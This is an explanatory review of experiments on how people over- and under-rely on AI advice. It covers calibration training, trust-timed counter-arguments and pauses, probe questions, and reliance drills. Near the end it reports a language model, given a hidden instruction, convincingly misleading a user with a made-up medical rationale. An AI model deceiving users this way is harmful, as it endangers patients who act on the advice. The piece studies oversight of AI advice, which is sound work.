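| Feedback (55 people) | Made 20 extra predictions beforehand, learned after each whether they had been right and suitably confident, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy | Better | No worse |

People who argued the opposite also tended to like the process less and be less satisfied with it, just as making people think harder lowered ratings in the meal-substitution experiment. The feedback exercise improved calibration without lowering ratings, but it needs cases with known answers and takes extra time.

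Ma and colleagues suspect that betting failed because losing coins wasn't motivating enough, and a bad bet cost at most 5 cents. The rules also gave people no financial reason to work out exactly how confident they were. A correct answer won the amount bet and a wrong one lost it, so anyone who thought they were more likely right than wrong would maximise their expected winnings by betting all 10 coins, whether they were 55% or 95% confident.

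All three exercises made people more accurate at judging incomes, even betting, which did not clearly improve calibration. The researchers think the exercises made people consider each case more carefully. Those who received feedback had also practised on 20 cases with the answers shown, so they could have learned about incomes as well as about their own calibration.

Participants also rated how much they agreed that their self-confidence had been appropriate. The control group, which had the worst calibration, agreed more strongly than people who had argued the opposite or received feedback. A developer who only asked people whether their confidence was well judged would have concluded that the two effective exercises did harm. People who haven't had to consider how they might be wrong may have little reason to doubt their confidence.

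### Less underreliance, but no less overreliance

Ma and colleagues chose the feedback exercise for their third study and gave it to 57 people but not to another 60. Everyone then judged incomes with an AI that showed its confidence. The trained group was better calibrated, had significantly less underreliance, and was more accurate both before and after seeing the advice. Overreliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

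Better calibration may explain the fall in underreliance, but so may the trained group's higher accuracy on their own. They got 78% right before seeing any advice, more than the untrained group and more than the AI's 75%. Someone who already has the right answer and keeps it when the AI agrees does not count as underrelying, so underreliance tends to fall as people get more answers right on their own, even if they respond to disagreement exactly as before.

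When trained people disagreed with the AI, they did not switch to its answer significantly more or less often, and they did not end up with the right answer significantly more often. The advice did not significantly improve their accuracy either. The exercise may therefore have reduced underreliance mainly by making people better at the task. A group that practised with the correct answers but received no feedback on confidence would help to separate the effect of practice from that of the feedback.

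Training did make people more likely, when they disagreed with the AI, to choose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. This is sensible if both confidence levels are well calibrated.

Following whichever confidence is higher can also lead to overreliance, which is one of the reasons Ma and colleagues give for the disappointing result. A person who is 70% confident in a right answer would give it up for a wrong answer in which the AI is 90% confident. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong in one of every ten answers it gives with 90% confidence. Training reduced errors when the AI was confident in a right answer or hesitant about a wrong one, but increased them when it was confidently wrong or hesitantly right.

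But this probably explains little of the result. In the first study, the AI made five mistakes in 20 cases. Only one was among its confident answers, and the other four were among answers with an average confidence of 60%. If the third study used the same mix, as its description suggests, following whichever answer had the higher confidence should have protected people from most of the AI's mistakes.

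A more basic limitation is that people can use their confidence to choose between their own answer and the AI's only when the two differ. If a person and the AI both assume that a highly educated manager earns more than $50,000, and both are wrong, the person sees no conflict. The study still counts this as overreliance. Practice could make such shared mistakes more common, because people would learn the same typical patterns that the model uses and miss the same exceptions. This could explain why errors fell when the AI was right but not when it was wrong, though the study did not test it.

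Ma and colleagues also note that training improved calibration only modestly. The shares of overconfident and underconfident answers both fell, but neither change was significant. Ma and colleagues had planned the sample size to detect a fairly large effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction in overreliance.

### A tutorial for people who overestimate themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, had earlier tried to correct people's view of their overall performance, not their confidence in each answer. Their 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four questions in each set. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

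In the first set, 101 people overestimated their score. They switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score accurately. Their final answers were correct 45% of the time, compared with 61% for the accurate group. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's own ability leads to underreliance.

But the causation could run the other way. People estimated their scores after receiving the advice, so rejecting a correct suggestion lowered their actual score and made them more likely to count as overestimators. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for confidence before showing the advice.

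Between the two sets, about half of the participants took a tutorial with four more questions. When they got one wrong, they saw the correct answer and an explanation of why theirs was wrong. Among the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their score in the first set, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

The effect on reliance was less encouraging. Overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which was not a significant change. Underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, and they became less likely to adopt correct advice and less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

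He et al. suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators think too highly of themselves, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to rely on it. Either could explain why they rejected good advice, but not why they also abandoned more correct answers to follow bad advice. Overall, they switched to the AI's answer about as often as before.

A simpler explanation is chance. Some people underestimate their score because they were lucky, and they will tend to do worse on the next set regardless of what happens in between. Likewise, some people overestimate their score because they were unlucky, and they will tend to do better. People selected because they misjudged their score should also misjudge the next one somewhat less, so the improvement in self-assessment is uncertain too.

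The experiment included people who had no tutorial, which allows a fairer test. When He and colleagues compared everyone's answers in the second set, the tutorial made no difference to accuracy or reliance that was significant by their corrected threshold. Neither the tutorial's benefit to overestimators nor its harm to underestimators is therefore proven.

Even a perfect estimate of one's total score would be of limited use against overreliance because, as Ma and colleagues point out, people have to decide separately whether to accept each piece of advice.

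### How using AI affects people's judgement of themselves

Both training programmes are based on the assumption that a person's confidence reflects their view of their own ability. Once people have seen an AI's answer, their confidence may also reflect what they think of the AI.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic questions from a law school admission test and had them consult ChatGPT at least once on each. In the first of two studies, 246 people averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had 16.5. They also thought ChatGPT would get about 17.7 right by itself, but it averaged 13.7. They may have overestimated their own scores largely because they overestimated ChatGPT.

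The second study added a comparison group without AI and promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. People with ChatGPT got 13.3 questions right and guessed 17.1, while people without it got 9.7 right and guessed 13.6. Both groups overestimated themselves by almost four questions, so the title of Aalto University's news item about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, overstates the evidence.

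People's confidence in individual answers was a poor guide to their mistakes, whether or not they used ChatGPT. People using ChatGPT reported an average confidence of 86% in their correct answers and 83% in their wrong ones, compared with 78% and 73% for people without it. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated how often a person would be more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. This was 62% with AI and 61% without, where 50% is no better than chance. People with AI were more confident in general but no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which they would need to do to avoid overreliance.

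The size of the overestimate depends on the model. These participants used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that got about a third of the questions wrong. Current models are much stronger, so a guess of 17 out of 20 might be too low for someone using one. If people state their confidence after seeing the AI's answer, calibration training would have to change as models improve.

There is better evidence that advice itself raises confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), people planned events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. One of the two experiments randomly assigned 300 people to receive an AI-written plan or no plan. Those who received a plan became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

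The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. People who chose to get the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but often didn't notice the missing step. Greater self-confidence didn't protect them from the AI's mistake, and may have come from the long, polished text that contained it.

Displaying an AI's confidence may also influence people's own confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomized experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. This could make most users' calibration worse. Ma and colleagues displayed the AI's confidence throughout their third study, so working with the AI could gradually undo what people had learned from the exercise. They measured calibration on people's first answers but didn't test how long the improvement lasted.

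Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues from studies like these that when people use AI, the quality of their output no longer reflects their understanding, yet they judge themselves by the output. This explanation fits the planning experiment well but the logic test less well, because people without AI overestimated their scores by as much, even though they had no polished output to mislead them.

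AI does not always leave people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants predicted their score on a six-question final test. On average, those who had worked without AI underestimated their score by 0.93 questions, and those who had used AI underestimated it by 0.53. Neither AI use nor feedback intended to help participants monitor their own thinking significantly changed the accuracy of these predictions. Trying to lower the AI users' confidence could therefore have made their self-assessments worse.

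People can also misjudge how much they will use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people expected to use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks but used it on 47%. The study found no evidence that using AI saved them time or effort.

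## Using reported trust to decide when to intervene

Pauses and counter-arguments take up people's time, so a designer would rather use them only when needed. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that having to keep watching information about a machine's reliability can also add to people's workload. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason used people's own trust ratings to decide when to intervene. When someone's trust was very low, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When it was very high, the AI gave reasons for doubt or made the person wait.

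Using reported trust to decide when to intervene works only if that trust predicts when people will misuse advice and the interventions help more at those moments than at others.

### Thirty problems, with a rating after each

Each participant worked through 30 problems under a decide-first protocol, with the AI's confidence shown as a percentage beside its answer. After learning the correct answer to each one, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task, based on everything they had seen so far. The researchers used each rating as the person's trust level for the next problem.

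Participants gave each trust rating before making the decision it was meant to predict, unlike in the meal-substitution and fact-checking experiments. Noticing an error in the advice for that decision therefore could not have lowered the rating.

Laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered science questions from school exams, which the researchers had cut down to the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. For example, they chose whether strong polarity or low pH makes water a good solvent for crystalline salts. Without help, they got 67% right. Doctors read descriptions of synthetic patients and chose among four diagnoses, getting 74% right without help. Each experimental group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

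The researchers simulated the AI by drawing a confidence level at random between 50% and 95% for each problem, then making the answer correct with that probability. This AI was right 71% of the time, slightly more often than the laypeople and slightly less often than the doctors. For the science questions, they also used an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time. Because the errors were random, the AI was no more likely to fail on hard questions than on easy ones, and it could give contradictory answers to two nearly identical questions. Real systems tend to fail on particular kinds of problem, which users can learn to recognise.

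### What the ratings predicted

Srinivasan and Thomason looked at problems on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they reported high trust and 8% when they reported lower trust, so high ratings marked moments when they were about three times as likely to overrely. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when they reported low trust and 40% otherwise.

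Across the three set-ups (doctors, and laypeople with each version of the AI), the correlation between trust and overreliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. These correlations describe groups of decisions, so they are not directly comparable to the average of 0.15 that Patton found between trust and reliance. The researchers pooled the decisions of everyone in a set-up, sorted them by trust level, and calculated the overreliance rate at each level. They then correlated trust level with overreliance rate, giving more weight to levels with more decisions.

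Averaging in this way removes most of the variation between individual decisions. For example, if we sort the doctors' decisions into two groups, high trust and lower trust, the correlation between trust and the overreliance rate is 1, because a straight line always fits two points. But across the individual decisions, the correlation between the same two trust levels and accepting a wrong diagnosis is at most about 0.25, however many decisions fall into each group.

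A doctor's trust rating does little to help predict whether they would accept the next wrong diagnosis. Doctors with high trust rejected 74% of the wrong diagnoses and doctors with lower trust rejected 92%, so the best guess is rejection either way. The ratings can still help decide when to intervene, because that only requires finding the moments when doctors are more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

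Pooling the decisions also leaves it unclear whether the high-trust ones came mostly from a few participants who trusted the AI throughout, or from many participants when they trusted it most. Adjusting an AI's behaviour from one problem to the next makes most sense if they came from many participants. If they came from a few, a single trust rating early in the session might work just as well.

Bakdash and Marusich (2017) warn in *Repeated Measures Correlation* that ordinary correlations on pooled or averaged data can mislead, because patterns between people may differ from patterns within each person. They describe a method for estimating the relationship within individuals. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* gives an example from research on fear and avoidance. People who were more afraid tended to avoid more, but in some individuals fear and avoidance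 were unrelated over time, and a few people avoided less when they were more afraid. Srinivasan and Thomason report no within-person analysis for trust.

They describe very high or low trust as a bias that impairs people's judgement. That may be right, but differences in knowledge could also explain the correlations. Someone who knows little science has good reason to trust the AI more and is also less able to see when it is wrong. Lowering that person's trust wouldn't give them the missing knowledge.

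### Reasons, counter-arguments and pauses

The researchers chose their thresholds from the patterns in this first study:

- At a trust rating of 4 or below, the AI added reasons supporting its answer.
- At 5 to 8, it gave only its answer and confidence, as usual.
- At 9 or 10, it added a counter-argument or, in a separate experiment, made the person wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer.

The language model GPT-4o wrote the supporting reasons and counter-arguments for every possible answer, right or wrong. A counter-argument included an endorsement of the AI's answer but also one or two reasons why it might be mistaken. For example, the AI diagnosed acute laryngitis in a seven-year-old with a sore throat and a changed voice, and the counter-argument was that the location of the pain might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis.

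At high-trust moments, people who got counter-arguments overrelied 10 to 23% less than people who got no intervention, depending on the set-up, and their final answers were 8 to 20% more accurate. At low-trust moments, supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13 to 31%. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or proportional changes. Laypeople and doctors both made fewer reliance errors in total, and were more accurate, when they got the two interventions in the same session than when they got either one alone.

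The counter-arguments also reduced the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates by 19 to 36%, a larger drop than in overreliance alone. Surprisingly, this means that in at least some set-ups, people must have rejected fewer correct answers after reading an argument against those answers.

One explanation is that the arguments contained useful information. GPT-4o could probably answer most of the school science questions correctly, so its arguments against correct answers would have tended to be weak. Its counter-argument about water began by calling strong polarity "the primary reason water is a good solvent", which supports the answer more than it undermines it. Participants were in effect getting a second opinion from a better-informed AI, and they may have benefited from that as much as from being prompted to think.

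The pauses gave people no new information, so they are a better test of whether extra thinking helps. Laypeople who had to wait 10 seconds when their trust was high made fewer errors of reliance and more accurate decisions. When trust was low, delaying the AI's answer with a 10-second message that it was thinking did not help. Everyone had already answered alone, which was one of the forcing designs in the meal-substitution experiment, so the pause seems to have helped beyond the effect of that safeguard. Srinivasan and Thomason say this shows that forcing is particularly useful when trust is high, but they didn't test the same pause at lower levels of trust.

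Part of the explanations' effect may also have come from waiting. People who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds after the advice appeared before giving a final answer. The paper doesn't report whether the counter-arguments had the same delay.

### The study with a real language model

Two further groups of 30 laypeople answered science questions with the help of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. The model worked through each question ten times. It gave its most common answer as advice and the share of attempts that reached that answer as its confidence. One group got no intervention. In the other, people with low trust saw reasoning from an attempt that supported the advice, and people with high trust saw reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer.

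With the intervention, overreliance at high-trust moments fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance at low-trust moments fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Final accuracy across both kinds of moment rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. These are useful gains, but when trusting participants had first disagreed with a wrong AI answer, they still switched to it more than two in five times.

The AI could show a counter-argument only if at least one of its ten attempts had reached the other answer. If it made the same mistake all ten times, it displayed 100% confidence and a trusting person got no counter-argument. Using trust to time counter-arguments was supposed to help when an AI is confidently wrong, but this version could not intervene when the AI was most confident.

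All these results at high and low trust are based on fairly few decisions. With the calibrated AI, a typical layperson would see about nine wrong AI answers in 30 problems and initially disagree with about six of them. Only the disagreements that occurred when the person's trust was 9 or 10 count towards overreliance at high trust. Someone who always trusted the AI that much would contribute far more of these decisions than someone who rarely did.

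The researchers also calculated each person's rates before averaging them, using only people with at least three relevant decisions. The trends were similar, but at high or low trust most groups had fewer than ten such people. The significance tests for the explanations did account for repeated decisions by the same person.

### Does the timing matter?

Some groups saw explanations on every problem, regardless of their trust. Constant supporting reasons produced no comparable improvement and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Constant counter-arguments helped less than occasional ones, and trusting people using the overconfident AI did worse with constant counter-arguments than with no intervention. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading explanations carefully when they see them every time, and that constant supporting reasons expose them to too many misleading ones.

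If people tire of constant explanations, however, showing them less often might be enough. The groups whose explanations depended on trust differed from the others in both when and how many explanations they saw, and no group saw the same number at random moments. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether the trust ratings selected the right moments or merely kept the explanations rare. The significance tests don't help either, because they compared the trust-timed explanations with no intervention, not with constant explanations.

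The comparison at high trust is also unreliable because, although the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the interventions could change later trust ratings and so change which decisions counted as high-trust. If counter-arguments made the most gullible participants more cautious, so that they stopped giving ratings of 9 or 10, the remaining high-trust decisions would come from more discerning people. Overreliance at high trust would then fall even if the counter-arguments had not helped those people. Comparing all the disagreements in each group largely avoids this problem. The groups with trust-timed counter-arguments still did better in almost every case, but by a smaller margin, and the researchers did not test those differences for significance.

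Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, included the missing comparison in a different task. Participants chose each time whether to transcribe distorted letters and numbers themselves or leave the task to an AI. The AI sometimes displayed its confidence before they chose. For 151 participants, the researchers chose at random when to show it. For another 52, a model used each person's earlier choices to predict how likely they were to hand over the task with and without seeing the AI's confidence. The model used these predictions and the AI's chance of success to decide when to show the confidence.

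As randomly timed confidence displays became rarer, people became worse at knowing when to use the AI. With timing based on a model's predictions, people did about equally well with few displays or many. This is evidence that good timing can matter, although the researchers recruited the two groups separately rather than assigning people to them at random. It doesn't show that trust ratings would provide good timing, because the model didn't use them.

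A more direct test could borrow the design of a health trial planned in *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, in which software randomly chooses one of three reminders for each participant at every mealtime. In a decision task, software could randomly choose whether to impose a pause on each problem. Researchers could then see whether the pause helps more when the person's last trust rating was 9 or 10 than when it was 5. If it helps equally at all ratings, there is no reason to use reported trust to decide when to impose a pause.

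### Trust without immediate feedback

Participants learned within moments of each decision whether the AI had been right. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that this is unrealistic for most settings. Jones and colleagues note that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice can arrive late, and that some historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a clear answer. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, emergency clinicians also said they lacked the consistent, timely and accurate feedback they needed to improve their diagnoses.

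Without feedback, people would have to rate the AI on how competent it seems and how often it agrees with them, so an AI that is persuasive but wrong could keep a high rating indefinitely. Its users might need warnings more than the participants in these experiments did, and a rule that triggers warnings when trust is high would at least keep warning them. But people who never see the AI fail might also give a 9 or 10 to a system that deserves it, and a threshold chosen for people who saw every error may work poorly without feedback.

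Even with feedback, high trust may be justified. If an AI were right 98% of the time, a rule that intervenes when trust is high would interrupt many people whose trust was well placed, usually when the advice was correct. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare a person's trust with the AI's actual ability instead of reacting to trust alone.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that uses reported trust to help decide when to intervene. It estimates the user's trust, mostly from whether they accept its answers and partly from their ratings, and subtracts an estimate of its own trustworthiness. If the gap is too large in either direction, it displays a warning and changes how the language model responds. In 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, the system reacted to changes in the two estimates, but the researchers did not test whether it improved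 anyone's decisions. They also found that it initially judged its trustworthiness from a general benchmark, not from evidence about the task at hand. A person's trust could match that score and still be far too high for a particular legal question.

### Inferring trust from a record of the interaction

A small check in the study found that asking people for ratings made little difference to how they used the AI's advice. But few people would agree to rate an AI after every question for long, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session. They developed their methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others, which contained 900 ratings.

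They judged the methods partly by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of moments flagged as high-trust that really are high-trust. Recall is the share of all high-trust moments that the method flags.

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Suppose a person's trust is high on 10 of 30 problems, and a program that tries to detect high trust flags 10 problems, 5 of them correctly. Its precision and recall are both 50%, so its F1 is 0.5, where a perfect score is 1. If the program interrupted the person on every problem it flagged, half of the interruptions would come at the wrong time, and it would miss half of the high-trust problems.

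| Estimate of trust based on | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the person's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running score of the AI's right and wrong answers | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same score, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Statistical model of how trust changes after each problem | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

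No method scored above 0.5 for either kind of moment. The statistical model followed the ratings best overall but was among the weaker methods at finding high trust, the task that matters most for preventing overreliance.

Even an F1 of 0.5 may be less impressive than it sounds. In the example above, a program that flagged all 30 problems would also have an F1 of 0.5, with a precision of one third and a recall of 100%. The paper doesn't report what flagging every problem would have scored on its data. Always making the same guess can score even higher when that guess is usually right. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) predicted whether people would judge an AI's answer to be correct. Always guessing that they would gave an F1 of 0.82, because people did so 69% of the time.

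Dhuliawala and colleagues, whose study interface Srinivasan and Thomason reused, had more success with a different signal, the size of people's bets. Their participants judged whether an AI's answers were right and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. A person's average past bet was the most useful predictor of their next one, more useful than the AI's stated confidence. The best model's predictions were off by an average of 1.8 cents, compared with 3.2 cents for a constant guess. This suggests that a person's own history is a better predictor than the AI's recent results, which the simple methods in the table mostly used. But bets don't quite measure trust in the AI, since someone could bet 10 cents that its answer was wrong.

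A system that aims to prevent overreliance may not need to infer trust. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) based their warnings on what people did. Participants used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes, and could check each image themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was 90% accurate in good weather but only 50% accurate in a storm, when people could do better by eye. If someone chose the automatic inspection in the storm after doing so at either of the previous two checkpoints, the system treated this as a sign of excessive trust and warned them.

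The study analysed data from 116 people. During the part of the storm when warnings could appear, those who got none inspected 22% of the images themselves, even though an on-screen indicator showed that the drone had become less reliable. Those who saw the written warning "This choice might not be a good idea" inspected 63% themselves. They also became significantly better at telling roads with potholes from those without, although the difference in the share of correct inspections (72% against 60%) was not significant. A red warning triangle, a sound and a cartoon face on the drone had smaller effects.

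The warnings worked without trust ratings and without telling people whether each inspection had been correct. But again no group received warnings at random moments, and the written warning came close to telling people what to do. The researchers had also programmed the system to treat the drone as less accurate than a person in bad weather. AI advisers often lack this kind of information; a medical chatbot, for example, has no similar sign that its next diagnosis is likely to be wrong.

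## Testing people with deliberately wrong advice

Okamura and Yamada could warn people about the simulated drone at the right moments because they had decided when it would fail. Researchers who plant a wrong answer in an AI's advice also know when the AI is wrong, so they can see who accepts that answer. A probe question has a known answer, and the AI's advice on it is deliberately wrong.

A probe is closer to the real decision than a prediction task. People see the advice and decide whether to use it, as they would on any other question. They don't know which question is the test, so they have no special reason to try harder on it, as people do when asked to predict the AI's output. Only the error is artificial, and accepting it is actual overreliance rather than just a sign that someone might overrely.

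Many of the experiments described so far used deliberately wrong advice to compare designs. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) used it to classify individuals quickly enough to change the help they got for the rest of the session.

### Doctors to fictional aliens

Participants played a doctor with 20 minutes to treat as many sick aliens as possible. Each alien was a logic puzzle with a list of symptoms, a set of rules and a choice of medicines. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with nearly the same task, describes an alien that is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Under the rules, brain fog causes low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with thirst, bloating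 and a migraine calls for tranquilizers. Vitamins also work, but they treat fewer of the symptoms. The best medicine earned 1 point, an inferior but valid one 0.5, and a wrong one nothing.

One clock counted down the shift and another showed a suggested limit of one minute per alien. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.7. People saw its advice either before they answered or after giving their own answer, and some puzzles came without advice.

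In the first experiment, with 147 people, the third puzzle was a probe, and so was every fourth puzzle after that for the first ten minutes. The probes were either easy or hard puzzles, and the researchers showed the wrong advice either before or after the person's own answer. Each person got only one of these four types of probe.

Swaroop and colleagues expected probes to distinguish overreliant people from others better when the puzzles were easy. Almost anyone might rely on the AI for a hard puzzle, but only someone who isn't checking should accept a wrong answer to an easy one. They also expected probes to work better when people saw the advice before trying the puzzle, because people who have already worked on a puzzle are less likely to accept a wrong answer.

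The researchers calculated how often each person accepted wrong or inferior advice during the first ten minutes and classified the half with the higher rates as overreliers. This label is relative, since half of even a very careful group would get it.

### What two probes could predict

Two probes were enough to put 92% of people in the correct half, compared with 50% by guessing. Easy probes worked significantly better than hard ones, but whether the advice came before or after the person's own answer made no significant difference. Easy probes with the advice afterwards did best, and the 92% appears to refer to this type alone, which would be about 34 of 37 people if the four groups were equal in size.

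Adding people's response times, their general reliance on the AI or their personality scores left the figure at 92%. The personality differences also varied between experiments. Overreliers scored lower on need for cognition and openness in the first experiment. Neither difference was significant in the second, where overreliers were more agreeable, less neurotic and less willing to consider opposing opinions.

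The 92% is probably too high, because the probes were among the questions used to measure the overreliance they were meant to predict. The paper's introduction describes the result as a prediction of overreliance on later questions, but its methods section defines the target as overreliance on all questions in the first half, when the probes appeared.

The overlap was large. At the average pace, a person would have met three or four probes in the first ten minutes and only about three other pieces of flawed advice. Suppose people tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each of six flawed recommendations, two of which were the probes used for the prediction. Nobody would have a stable tendency to overrely, yet predictions from the two probes would still put about 66% of people in the correct half.

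Overlap alone therefore can't produce 92%, but it makes the comparison with other measures unfair, because responses to the probes were part of the behaviour being predicted and answers to a personality questionnaire were not.

In their earlier study, Swaroop and colleagues ran a cleaner test by using overreliance in the first ten minutes to predict overreliance in the next ten. The prediction was clearly better than chance, but a rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that only 67% to 69% of people stayed in the same half. Part of the shortfall is noise, because each person saw few flawed recommendations in ten minutes. Well-chosen probes may also reveal more than the errors people happen to encounter. Still, if ten minutes of behaviour predicts the next ten only this well, two probes are unlikely to reach 92% on later questions.

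### Changing the help people get

The second experiment used the probes to decide what help people should receive. All 526 participants got two easy probes with the advice after their own answer, which took about six minutes. Swaroop and colleagues then gave some of them a personalised policy, which they had worked out from the data of their earlier study:

- Overreliers saw advice before answering when the AI was certain, and no advice when it was uncertain.
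- Everyone else saw advice before answering, except on easy puzzles where the AI was certain. On those they had to answer first.

The researchers thought careful people could benefit even from wrong advice, because ruling out a wrong medicine is quick and solves part of the puzzle. Other participants got the policy meant for the opposite group, got advice before every answer, or got a random mix. The table shows how far people's average scores were above or below the AI's, and how long people took.

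| Help after the two probes | Overreliers: score against the AI's | Overreliers: seconds per puzzle | Others: score against the AI's | Others: seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +0.03 | 32.5 | +0.05 | 50.6 |
| The opposite group's policy | −0.03 | 37.5 | +0.08 | 39.8 |
| Advice before every answer | −0.03 | 31.0 | +0.09 | 43.5 |
| Random mix | −0.10 | 39.1 | +0.09 | 48.6 |

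Overreliers scored significantly higher with the personalised policy than with any other policy. The other half scored about equally well with all four policies, but were significantly slower with the personalised policy than with advice before every answer or with the policy meant for overreliers. Across all participants, personalisation did not significantly improve scores.

The study's design almost guaranteed the gain for overreliers. The simulated AI counted as uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong and as certain at all other times, so overreliers on the personalised policy never saw a wrong medicine recommended and had no wrong advice to accept. Real systems are sometimes confidently wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that good estimates of uncertainty may not be realistic.

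The probes may also have been unnecessary. People who were not overreliers did at least as well, and were much faster, when they were deliberately given the overreliers' policy. Combining the two groups that received this policy suggests that giving it to everybody would have led to scores about 0.06 above the AI's at 36 seconds per puzzle, compared with 0.04 and 42 seconds for the personalised policy. The difference in scores could easily be due to chance, and in the first experiment the overreliers' policy gave the other half no such advantage in speed. But a designer whose AI could detect its own mistakes would have little reason to test people before withholding those mistakes.

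Probes would be more useful with an AI whose uncertainty estimates are poor. Withholding all doubtful advice would then also remove a lot of correct advice, so it would help to know which people can be trusted to check that advice. The experiment did not test this.

It does provide evidence that two probes predict something about later behaviour, this time without any overlap. With the random mix, people the probes had marked as overreliers later scored 0.19 lower than the others. Some of that gap may reflect skill, since people who are bad at logic puzzles are more likely both to fail a probe and to score poorly afterwards.

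A label based on two probes may also go out of date. In the second half of the session, people the probes had classed as careful accepted 41% of wrong recommendations under the personalised policy, compared with 18% under the random mix. In the first experiment, where everyone had a random mix for the first ten minutes, careful people later accepted 22% under every policy. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the mix taught people to check the AI's answers, and that those who moved to another policy after six minutes hadn't yet learned to. This analysis was exploratory, and the random mix also showed advice first less often, which may have protected people. If Swaroop and colleagues are right, a person's overreliance depends partly on the help they have already had, and a system would have to keep testing each person.

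People's ratings were a reasonable guide here. In the second experiment, the careful half rated the overreliers' policy significantly more helpful than the other three, and they also worked fastest with it.

### Planting errors in working systems

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes running similar tests at work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes its AI system give bad advice and sees whether the person using it notices. People who accept the advice fail and get a warning, and those who keep failing might have to take a course.

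Researchers can write the wrong advice by hand, but it takes less work to have a language model produce it by giving the model a hidden instruction. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, an exam question about a breathless woman whose second heart sound was widely split. The model usually chose the correct answer, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. When they told it to mislead the user convincingly, it chose a narrowed heart valve and made up a reason.

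Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients' emails. In about one in a thousand drafts, the model would add a small but medically important mistake. If the doctor tried to send it, the system would block the email and flag the doctor as possibly overreliant.

At that rate, a hospital could learn little about any one doctor from the drills. A doctor who sends 30 AI-drafted emails a day would meet about seven drills a year. One who catches 80% of planted errors would still have a 79% chance of missing at least one of the seven, so a rule that flags every failure would flag most careful doctors too. The results would be more useful for assessing a whole department, because the hospital could pool hundreds of drills.

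The paper defines overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that one would have solved better alone, so a doctor who fails a drill isn't necessarily overreliant. The drill doesn't record what the doctor would have written unaided, so the organisation has to choose errors that a competent person would rarely make. This is another reason to use easy probes.

### What a drill needs

Swaroop and colleagues wrote the rules for their aliens, so they knew every answer. A hospital may not learn the right diagnosis for weeks, if at all. It could use old cases in which the diagnosis is settled, but Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors would know the patient was fake. With real patients, it is safer to plant advice that is wrong whatever the diagnosis, such as ten times the normal dose of a drug.

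Blocking the email keeps the deliberate error from harming the patient, and the delay is usually harmless because most emails to doctors can wait a little. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills in an emergency and would have investigators check afterwards for any harm. For some work, such as the command of nuclear weapons, they rule out live drills and would use a separate training environment instead. A training environment is safer but less realistic, because people know that someone is watching how carefully they check.

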